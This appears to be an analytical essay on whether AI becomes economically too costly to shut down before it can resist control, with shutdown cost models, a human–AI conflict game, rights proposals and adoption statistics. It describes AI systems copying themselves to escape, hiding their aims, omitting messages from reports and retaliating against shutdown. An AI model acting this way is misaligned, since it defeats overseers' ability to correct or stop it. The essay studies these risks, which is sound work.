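# Whether AI economic entrenchment precedes AI capability to resist control

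## The claim and the two thresholds it compares

People who run an artificial intelligence (AI) system can normally stop it by revoking its permissions, cutting its network connection or turning off the computers it runs on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In the familiar version, a system is clever enough to defeat its operators. But operators can also lose control while they can still turn the system off, if stopping it would cause losses they are unwilling to accept. The claim is that AI systems will become too costly to stop before they become capable of resisting control.

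*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies a method from safety engineering to a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to monitor chat messages. Suppose such an agency has worked this way for five years. Message traffic has grown far beyond what people could read. Most of the analysts have retired, and the agency no longer trains new ones. Then a technician finds hints that the agents are leaving certain messages out of their reports. The director has the legal authority and the practical means to stop the agents. But if she does, the agency will see almost nothing for a year, and everyone will blame her for any attack it misses. So she orders a review and leaves the agents running.

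The agents in this story need not resist, or even be at fault. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the same condition in general terms: an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

### Entrenchment and resistance

An *overseer* is whoever has the authority and the technical means to stop a system, such as the director, a developer, a regulator or a government. The *shutdown cost* is everything that people lose when the system stops, after they have used any fallbacks they have. A *fallback* is another model, ordinary software or a trained person able to take over the task.

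The *entrenchment point* is the time after which overseers would not order a shutdown on the evidence they could realistically have, because the shutdown cost is too high. Evidence matters because an overseer weighs the cost of stopping against the harm she expects from carrying on. Almost any director would stop the agents if she had proof that they were about to start a war, but this one has only a technician's hints. Sienicki and Sienicki note that tests can miss behaviour that appears only under other conditions of use, and that the volume and speed of automated decisions limit what people can inspect, so hints may be the most that overseers usually get.

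The *resistance point* is the time after which a system could prevent, evade or survive a determined shutdown attempt. For example, it might copy itself to computers that the overseer does not know about. A system that blocks one shutdown command but stops when an engineer unplugs it has not reached this point, because a determined attempt would go beyond that one command.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), predecessor of the 2026 review, draws a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people delegate decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them, because the decisions are too fast or opaque to follow or because people trust the systems. According to the report, researchers have focused more on active scenarios. Entrenchment overlaps with passive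 loss of control but differs from it, since the director still watches the agents and trusts them less than she did last week.

If the entrenchment point comes first, there is a period when a shutdown order would work but nobody gives one. A more capable system that arrives during that period inherits its weaker predecessors' customers, permissions and data connections, along with the overseers' reluctance to order a shutdown.

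Others argue that AI will be able to resist control before it becomes economically entrenched. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a standard version of this argument. An AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until it could escape onto the internet, and its developer might not notice when it gained that ability. By the time anyone looked, it could have code running elsewhere. This could happen even if society did not depend on the AI at all. But the page also says that companies are reluctant to turn off their revenue streams, and it describes developers finding reasons to dismiss one warning sign after another. So this account of escape still relies on a mild form of entrenchment to explain why nobody acts beforehand.

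AI might also reach the two thresholds at about the same time, since the same progress contributes to both. Firms will come to rely on a model that can run a warehouse network unsupervised for a month, and that model presumably has some of the skills it would need to keep itself running somewhere else.

One of the points may also never arrive. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that dependence need not end in paralysis, because independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures all make interruption less disruptive. An agency could even move back from a point it had already passed by rehiring and retraining its analysts. Conversely, societies could come to depend permanently on systems that never become able to resist control. This is close to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence through delegation.

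### What exactly would stop

Whether an overseer can tolerate a shutdown depends on how much she intends to shut down. The agency's case looks quite different at three levels of shutdown.

If the agency's supplier finds a fault in the newest version of a model and withdraws it, the agency goes back to the previous version, loses some accuracy, and carries on the same day. If a court orders the supplier to stop serving all its models, the agency has to move to a rival, rewrite its instructions and repeat its security checks, which might take months but is possible. If the government orders a halt to every *frontier model* (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), the agency can't use the rival's models either. It has to fall back on ordinary software and human analysts, whom it no longer employs, and every bank and hospital in the country is looking for trained people in the same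 week.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) refers to this last level when it compares AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense losses. The comparison is a forecast about how enmeshed AI may become, and it poorly describes any single model version. An overseer can be far from the entrenchment point for one version and well past it for all frontier models together, so the claim is not definitely true or false until someone states the level.

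A cheap shutdown is also not always useful. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in, and they require a fallback to be sufficiently independent of the failure that made the shutdown necessary. If the agents drop messages because of a quirk in one version, the previous version is a good fallback. If the cause is common to how all developers train their models, switching to another developer's model keeps the service running but leaves the fault in place, and only the broadest shutdown would remove the danger.

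Both thresholds tend to come earlier as the level rises from a single model version to all frontier models. Stopping all frontier models costs at least as much as stopping any one of them, although the danger that justifies the order may also be larger. An attempt to stop all of them fails as soon as any one can survive it. The overseer also changes with the level. A customer can drop a version and a developer can withdraw its whole range, but AI services can run across many data centres and jurisdictions, and there may be no single body with the authority to stop every frontier model.

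### Where the idea comes from

An early statement of the dependence argument appears in *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), a manifesto against industrial technology that Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, wrote under the name FC. Kaczynski killed three people in a bombing campaign that lasted 17 years. The Washington Post printed the manifesto on 19 September 1995, after he threatened to send another bomb unless the Post or The New York Times published it. The US Attorney General and the director of the FBI had recommended publication.

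The relevant passage begins by supposing that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. Kaczynski does not expect people to hand power to the machines deliberately, or the machines to seize it. He expects drift. People let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. In time the decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for human beings to make intelligently, and at that stage turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". (He also considers a branch in which humans keep control, and there he expects a tiny elite to hold it.)

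Kaczynski's passage explains how dependence alone could end human control, but it does not show that dependence comes before the capability to resist control. It assumes from the start that machines already surpass people at everything. Such machines could presumably resist a shutdown too, though Kaczynski argues that they would not need to.

The argument reached a much larger audience through Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted the passage and named its author only on the following page. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on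 the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained, fairly, that commentators had seized on the quotation although Joy's own thesis lay elsewhere. Joy worried most that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines could copy themselves and get out of control, which is a concern about resistance to control rather than economic entrenchment. Joy's essay also records a reply from the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis seems to have meant this as reassurance, but in Kaczynski's account, getting used to such changes is how people come to depend on machines they can no longer turn off.

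Twenty years later, Yampolskiy (2020) reproduced the passage in *On Controllability of AI*, whose main argument is instead that people cannot fully control advanced AI, even in principle. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Again, the dependence argument appears next to a resistance argument, with no discussion of which condition would arrive first.

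Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, give an example from ordinary policy, in which law enforcement agencies deploy AI to make communities safer and later discover that the systems have raised the *reported* sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding information about failures. If nobody notices such failures until AI is integral to the running of society, correcting them may be very difficult or even impossible. They suggest that a gradual takeover of this sort, in which people do not quite realise that they are losing control until society depends almost entirely on AI, may be more plausible than the sudden rise of a single misaligned system. They add to Kaczynski's argument the danger that people will discover the fault only after they have come to depend on the system. Their argument assumes that AI will become good enough, though not necessarily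 better than people at everything, for people to want to automate most of the economy with it, and that people may not understand the systems well enough to be sure of their aims.

More recently, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) made the shift of emphasis explicit, arguing that AI systems' capabilities matter less than what humans are unable to do.

### Sourbut's six properties and his forecast

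The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut came closer to claiming which threshold is reached first. In 2023, officials at Britain's foreign ministry asked him whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous, and he listed six properties that make a system hard to unplug. A system does not need all six, because enough of any one may make it hard to unplug. Sourbut does not use the two thresholds himself, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

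| Property | How it makes stopping harder | Threshold it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react, even if they still have access to it | Either |
| Imperceptibility | People do not notice its growing power, or its harmful ends, until too late | Both: it hides the evidence an overseer needs, and it helps a system to evade her |
| Robustness | The system has no single point of failure, so people must find and stop many parts | Resistance |
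| Dependence | Other things that people value would fail along with it | Entrenchment |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection repel or deter an attempt | Mainly resistance, though legal and public support also raise the cost |
| Expansionism | The system replicates, spreads or grows | Mainly resistance, though wider use also deepens dependence |

Sourbut also argues that dependence gives people a reason to oppose a shutdown, which the agency example leaves out. Whatever would fail along with the system is valuable to somebody, perhaps as a livelihood or only as a comfort. People would have to agree before "we" could unplug the system, and Sourbut compares this difficulty with climate policy, where people struggle to act together even though the risk is relatively clear.

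He expects the most immediate effects to come from dependence. He expects the pressure against unplugging AI systems to come perhaps as much from emotional attachment and concern for their welfare as from economic need. He thinks the welfare concern is probably misplaced for present and near-future systems, but acknowledges that nobody knows. Someone who regards an AI as a friend or partner would object to its removal whatever fallback was available.

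He places imperceptibility, defence and expansionism later because of developers' incentives. Developers who compete for customers gain when people rely on their products, but they have more mixed reasons to build a system that hides, defends itself or spreads, even though the system itself could benefit from all three. These properties might still appear early through mistakes or malice, or because nobody understands how the models work internally. Otherwise, he thinks they are more likely to appear after situationally aware artificial general intelligence, meaning a broadly capable system that can recognise what it is and what circumstances it is in.

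Sourbut presents this as an expectation. He measured nothing and gave no dates or probabilities. His forecast is also weaker than the claim that entrenchment comes first, because dependence could cause the earliest trouble and still leave overseers willing to order a shutdown when one was needed. Robustness doesn't fit neatly into the sequence either. Engineers already build services that survive the loss of a machine or a whole data centre. That redundancy would also benefit a system resisting control, though it serves the operators for as long as they remain in control. His marker for the later properties has also begun to change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. This is only one ingredient of situational awareness and far from all of it, but the gap between his early and late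 properties may be narrower than it looked in 2023.

### Whether a system would want to resist

The claim compares people's willingness with machines' ability, so whether a machine would want to resist is a separate question. Sourbut sets it aside for the same reason. According to a well-known argument, many machines would want to resist, because a system with an ongoing task will often do better at it if it prevents its operator from stopping it. Sienicki and Sienicki reply that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that it does not follow that every capable AI must resist intervention.

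Risk assessments also keep the two questions apart. The *International AI Safety Report* states that the likelihood of active loss of control depends on whether systems acquire the necessary capabilities and whether they use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise separates capabilities from propensities, meaning how often and why systems use those capabilities. It repeats the International AI Safety Report's judgement that capabilities remain insufficient for a loss of control, so it does not provide a second, independent assessment of them.

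Leaving out motive affects the resistance threshold more than the entrenchment threshold. Entrenchment doesn't require the machine to have a motive, so the director would be just as stuck with agents that obeyed every command. A system past the resistance point may do no harm if it never resists, and its overseers might not learn that it can. Evidence that models seldom resist in tests therefore helps in estimating how dangerous the resistance point would be, but is of little use in estimating when it comes.

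## When an overseer would still choose to shut a system down

The director of the intelligence agency left her AI agents running because a year without them looked worse than the danger a technician had hinted at. Whether that was sensible depends on five quantities. Let p be the probability, given her evidence, that the system is dangerous, H the harm a dangerous system will do if she leaves it running, and C the loss from shutting the system down. A dangerous system may be able to resist, so let q be the probability that an attempt to stop it succeeds, and R the extra harm it does if the attempt fails, perhaps by sabotaging whatever it can still reach.

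If she leaves the system running, her expected loss is pH. If she orders a shutdown, she pays C in any case, and if the system is dangerous and the attempt fails she suffers H and R as well. That makes an expected loss of C + p(1 − q)(H + R). Comparing the two shows that shutdown pays when

p[qH − (1 − q)R] > C

The bracket is what she can expect to gain by trying to stop a system that really is dangerous: the harm she averts if the attempt works, less the extra harm she provokes if it doesn't. Dividing C by the bracket gives the probability of danger above which she should act:

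p* = C / [qH − (1 − q)R]

If the bracket is zero or negative, an attempt does no good on average, even against a system she knows to be dangerous, so no evidence could justify one. Evidence also couldn't justify an attempt if the bracket is positive but smaller than C, because p* would then exceed 100%.

This calculation is crude. It treats a loss of $2 trillion as exactly twice as bad as a loss of $1 trillion, assumes that she bears all of C even when the attempt fails, and leaves out the option of deciding later.

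### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a dangerous system would do $10 trillion of harm. If stopping it costs $0.1 trillion and is certain to work, then p*, the probability of danger at which stopping the system becomes worthwhile, is 1%. An overseer at that threshold should be willing to stop 99 harmless systems to catch one dangerous one. If people come to rely on the system until stopping it costs $1 trillion, p* rises to 10%. If the system can also defeat half of all attempts to stop it, p* rises to 20%. If each failed attempt also provokes another $5 trillion of harm, p* rises to 40%.

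| Shutdown cost | Attempt certain to work | Half of attempts fail | Half fail, and failure adds $5 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| $3 trillion | 30% | 60% | No evidence is enough |

The effects of dependence and partial resistance on p* multiply. Raising the cost from $0.1 trillion to $1 trillion makes p* ten times higher in every column, and the resistance in the last column makes it four times higher whatever the cost. Suppose the best evidence an overseer could realistically get would put the danger at 15%. She would stop a system that people relied on heavily but that couldn't resist, where p* is 10%, and one that could resist but that few people relied on, where p* is 4%. But she would leave running a system with both properties, because its p* is 40%.

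The entrenchment point therefore depends partly on how well a system can resist shutdown. A system that defeats half of all attempts can still lose to a determined overseer, but its partial ability to resist has already brought the entrenchment point closer. Economic dependence has less effect on the resistance point. It does little to help a system survive a determined attempt, although it may tempt overseers to make a less determined one, such as closing one data centre at a time to spare their customers.

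Once resistance is high enough, the shutdown cost stops mattering. With R at $5 trillion, the bracket reaches zero when q falls to one third, and the overseer should then leave the system alone even if stopping it were free. She is not entrenched, because the shutdown cost plays no part in her decision.

If an overseer waits for better evidence, the threshold p* may rise in the meantime. Suppose she starts with a suspicion of 0.5% when p* is 1%. A year later, her investigators have raised the suspicion to 8%, and growing reliance on the system has raised p* to 10%. Her suspicion is sixteen times higher but still below p*, so by this calculation she should leave the system running. How fast C grows in practice depends on how widely firms adopt AI and how easily they can remove it, and q depends on what systems can do against a determined operator.

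### When the harm is extinction

The world would survive a loss of $10 trillion, but many people who worry about AI fear human extinction, and using extinction as H changes the result considerably. Many people would refuse to put a price on extinction, but this example values it at $10,000 trillion. R drops out because a failed attempt can hardly make extinction worse. If a shutdown costs $1 trillion and has even odds of success, p* is one in 5,000. If it had only a 1% chance of working, p* would still be 1%. On these figures, no ordinary economic loss should deter an overseer.

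She might reply that she thinks p is below one in 5,000, which is a very confident position. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers put the odds at about 19% that humans will lose control of future advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. That figure is for future systems in general, so she could accept it and still think the model in front of her is harmless. But tests that miss some kinds of behaviour can't justify an estimate as low as hers.

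Her doubt is a stronger objection to the rule than to the number. A rule of stopping any system with a one in 5,000 chance of being lethal would probably have kept every recent frontier model switched off, and the people who run such models have evidently not adopted it. Salib and Goldstein note that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Their companies went on building more capable models. This suggests that overseers give a large H, multiplied by a small and disputed p, much less weight than the formula implies, though it doesn't show that the executives are right.

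Another reply is that the shutdown would itself kill people. If hospitals, power grids and food deliveries relied on frontier models, C would include deaths. But the death toll would have to be enormous to offset extinction. Suppose that stopping every frontier model would kill eight million people, while a dangerous system would kill all eight billion. If the shutdown attempt is certain to work, p* is only 0.1%. To raise it to 10%, the shutdown would have to kill 800 million. p* reaches 100% only when C is as large as H, as it is in Kaczynski's comparison of switching off the machines with suicide. The reply is much stronger when the feared harm is smaller. If a dangerous system would kill a million people and stopping it would kill 100,000, p* is 10%.

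Finally, overseers may not bear all of H. In an extinction, executives would die with everyone else, but each would lose only her own life. People often accept small risks of death for money or status, and an executive who counts only her own life may accept a risk that would be monstrous if she counted everyone's. The reply is stronger for harms short of extinction, because the people who decide may lose very little.

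### Parties that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment proof if it cannot pay in full what a court finds it owes. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he loses everything either way. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because the utility can't lose more than it has. In his model, parties with few enough assets take no care when the law makes them pay for any harm they cause. Above that level, they take more care as their assets grow.

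An AI developer could be in the utility's position. In the case where H is $10 trillion, C is $1 trillion and the attempt is certain to work, p* for society is 10%. Suppose the developer would bear half the shutdown cost and has $1 trillion with which to pay damages. Its own threshold is $0.5 trillion divided by $1 trillion, or 50%. If p is between 10% and 50%, the developer would keep running a system that society would want it to stop. Shavell (2005) found that parties with too few assets also engage in risky activities too often, so such a developer would also be too ready to deploy the system.

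Insurance doesn't reliably solve this problem. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never otherwise bear, so he may sensibly go without. A negligence rule does better in Shavell's model, because a party that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident follows. Under such a rule, a court might excuse an AI developer that ordered a shutdown as soon as the evidence required it, even if the attempt failed. That gives the developer a stronger reason to act than a rule under which stopping only lowers its chance of having to pay. Pommey (2026) also shows that once the parties responsible for safety cannot pay in full, the way the regulator divides penalties among them can change the result.

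Salib and Goldstein point to the opposite distortion. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals people do not want, gains most of the benefit, while the AI may retaliate against anyone who could side with the company. Such a company ignores R, the harm from retaliation. With C at $1 trillion and even odds of success, it would act at 20% when the right threshold was 40%. An overseer that bears too little of the harm can therefore be too quick to shut a system down as well as too slow. Being too slow seems likelier while systems can barely resist, because R is then small and the company's share of H still matters.

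### Threats that nobody would carry out

A government might try to correct the developer's incentives by threatening to take its models off the market. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining during the nuclear arms race, explained why such threats can fail (The Monkey Cage, *Thomas Schelling has died*, 2016). Punishing an offender usually hurts the punisher too, so once the offence has happened, the punisher may decide that the punishment isn't worth it. A farsighted offender expects this and goes ahead. To make the threat credible, the punisher has to bind himself in advance to carry it out, however much it hurts him.

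A fine larger than a developer can pay fails to deter because the amount the government can actually collect is too small compared with the harm. A shutdown would hurt the developer enough to deter it, but the threat fails if the government would not carry it out because its own citizens would also be hurt. Announcing a harsher penalty solves neither problem. Raising a fine beyond the developer's assets adds nothing to what it can lose, and a threat to stop all frontier models is less believable than a threat to stop one. A government can make fines work by requiring developers to hold more assets. To make the threat of shutdown work, it has to reduce C, mainly by keeping fallbacks ready, or give up its freedom to back out.

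An overseer can have good reason to give up that freedom. According to the Nobel announcement quoted by Indiana University, Schelling showed that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options, and that uncertain retaliation is more credible than certain retaliation. A legislature could, for example, make every licence to run a frontier model lapse unless officials renewed it. Or, if nobody would believe a regulator's threat of a guaranteed shutdown costing $1 trillion, the regulator could commit itself to a procedure with a 5% chance of causing that shutdown, at an expected cost of $50 billion. But a government that binds itself to act on weak evidence will sometimes bear the full cost of stopping a harmless system.

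People might also hope to deter the AI itself by threatening to shut it down. After a serious offence p would be high, so the threat would be believable as long as C stayed below the bracketed term in the formula. With C at $3 trillion, as in the last column of the table, the threat would not be believable even if everyone knew the system was dangerous, and a system able to plan could work that out.

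### The game between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein doubt that threats would deter a misaligned AI, because they think it would already expect people to shut it down, so the threat of a further penalty would add nothing. They model a game between humans and moderately powerful AI systems, which have some chance of escaping or defeating human control but could also lose. Each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

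| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If they ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same holds for the humans, so both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact sizes.

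The payoff of 5,000 for attacking an AI that does not fight back is based on the assumption that the shutdown cost, C, is negative because a better fallback is ready. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company will want to switch off even a partly misaligned system, because one whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. This assumption is reasonable for a single model version with a successor waiting, but not for all frontier models together.

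Making the humans dependent on the AI does not by itself produce peace, though, because the AI still has a reason to attack. Suppose the humans rely on the AI so heavily that conflict would leave them at −500, worse off than if they gave in, while the AI's payoffs stay the same. The AI still does best by attacking, but the humans now do best by not fighting back, so the AI gets 5,000 and the humans get 0.

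Salib and Goldstein first consider giving the AI a right not to be switched off or deleted. In their example, this transfers a payoff of 1,500 from the humans to an obedient AI, enough to make obedience better for it than rebellion. But if the payoff from a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works, because any sum large enough to satisfy the AI would make the humans prefer to ignore it. The AI also has reason to suspect that people will withdraw a right that leaves them so much worse off.

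"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, supported by rights to own property and to sue for certain wrongs. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this one, but a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it if it were broken. In the paper's model, each bargain gives both sides a payoff of 3. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized, so both should prefer to keep trading.

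### Whether trade keeps the peace

Even then, mutual attack remains possible, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that the larger gains from trade should draw both sides towards peace. The larger those gains are, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will keep trading. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should keep trading only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough.

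The model's result also depends on both sides being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more bargains. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each bargain is worth 0.1% less to a side than the one before, even endless bargains are worth only 3,000 in total, so seizing 5,000 is always better. A small chance after each bargain that the other side will attack, or will no longer need to trade, has the same effect as a discount. The payoffs are schematic, so real trade might be valuable enough to overcome this, but repetition alone doesn't guarantee that trading is better than attacking.

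Evidence from human affairs gives the idea some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded, and a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review they cite counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, a 2024 summary of their argument, they wrote that the gains from commerce are why economically interdependent countries go to war less often. In their 2026 article, they write a little more cautiously that these gains may be the reason. In all these cases, both sides were human and would go on needing things that other people could supply.

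Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will give AIs a reason to cooperate with people. This is the principle that hiring someone worse than you at a job can make sense if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, losing $500 of work, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that didn't need human labour and had little to fear from a fight would have no reason to cooperate.

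Trade discourages conflict while humans and the AI need each other, but it also weakens the humans' threat to shut the AI down the whole time. The danger comes if the AI stops needing people while people still need the AI. By then, years of profitable exchange will have raised C, and humans, unlike the AI, will have too much to lose from a conflict to risk one.

Trade could also give people smaller threats that they would be willing to carry out. Once an AI has money and contracts to lose, Salib and Goldstein suggest, courts could fine it or bar it from certain transactions, with small penalties for small offences. Collecting a fine is far less disruptive than shutting down a service on which millions of people rely, so the threat is credible. It works only while the AI's property stays within a court's reach, so Salib and Goldstein would also forbid AIs from improving themselves without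 human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence.

They argue that even an imperfect off switch would deter an AI from all-out conflict, because any chance of losing everything would weigh heavily. That chance is the switch's reliability multiplied by the probability that somebody would press it, so even a switch that always works would not deter an AI that can see nobody will use it. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs badly and people only modestly. Triggering it automatically would remove the doubt about whether anyone would act. But the harm to people would be modest only if the economy could manage without those chips.

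Salib and Goldstein consider whether granting rights early could create a point of no return, after which people would find it very hard to agree to get rid of AI systems. They expect that a frightening event, such as a failed attempt to seize power, would unite people against the AIs, and that the AIs' legal rights would not stop them. Such an event would push p close to 100% but would not change C or q. In the costliest case of the worked example, the overseer would not shut the system down even if p were 100%. Some dangerous systems would also never cause such an event. The agency's agents, for example, only left certain messages out of their reports.

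## How fast AI use is spreading and how hard it is to remove

Shutting AI down becomes more disruptive as more people use it and as those people lose the means to manage without it. Most published figures measure the number of users or the amount of money involved, which shows how far AI has spread but not how hard it would be to remove.

### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI counts the people who use ChatGPT at least once a week. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists the company's announced figures in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026): 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. The count more than tripled in the year to October 2025, then grew by half over the following year. ChatGPT reached one billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, according to PYMNTS's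 *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). More than 100 million users, roughly one in twelve, pay for it. The weekly count includes both programmers who work with ChatGPT all day and people who asked it for one recipe.

The best data series on firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks a national sample of them whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until autumn 2025, the question covered only the production of goods or services. On that wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a Washington think tank. In November the bureau widened the question to any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3%, mostly because of the new wording. On the new question, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at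 Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The share of firms using AI is 18% when every firm counts equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on the same survey, weights each firm by its number of employees and puts the share at 32%. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI.

Developer revenue has grown much faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives the main figures. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier, and $11.6 billion of it came in the second quarter. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in the year to September. The company also reported net revenue retention of about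 900%, which means that its existing customers were spending around nine times as much as they had a year before. (It warned investors that this growth may not last.)

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as "scaling", so these figures could include agents that do minor tasks such as sorting invoices.

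### Why none of these is a shutdown cost

Spending on AI seems the closest measure of the shutdown cost because it is already in dollars, but it understates that cost wherever there is no fallback. The shutdown cost depends on what people would lose without AI, which can be much more than they pay for it. A household's water bill is small, for example, but the household would pay many times as much to avoid having no water.

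When a good rival exists, spending on an AI model overstates the loss if it disappears. A firm that pays $1 million a year for one coding model may lose only a few days' work, because a competitor's model does nearly the same job at nearly the same price. ChatGPT also has large rivals. Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta has reported more than a billion for its assistant, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Monthly counts run higher than weekly ones, so these figures don't show that either has caught up with ChatGPT. Still, most people who lost ChatGPT could open Gemini in the same browser. If every frontier model stopped, they would have no such replacement, and the amount they had been paying would be a poor measure of their loss.

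A US Chamber of Commerce survey found that 78% of small businesses using AI thought limited access would slow their growth, and 75% thought it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. The Chamber lobbies for business, and "limiting access" could mean anything from a monthly cap to a ban. Still, the answers show that many owners would object to a restriction, which matters politically even if they overestimate the harm.

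How owners use AI suggests a smaller loss. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. A companion article, The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), adds that 86% of the users relied on standalone chatbots, 18% used agents, and 73% paid nothing or less than $100 a month. An owner who uses a chatbot in a browser can switch to another in minutes. These graduates are not typical of small businesses, but they are probably keener on AI than most.

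The lowest estimate comes from a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, run between November 2025 and January 2026. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. If these reports are accurate, most of these firms could have given up AI that winter and lost almost nothing. But executives may not notice gains that their staff make informally, and firms have deployed many more agents since. Still, the survey suggests that a technology can be widely used before firms depend on it.

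### The argument that AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which requires organisations to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Better models can speed up research without speeding up adoption. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they redesigned the factory floor around many small motors.

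In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in safety-critical work, where a mistake can kill someone and nobody can fully explain why a complex model made it. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software maker, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. They also discount headline user counts, because many people who have tried generative AI use it for only a small part of their working hours.

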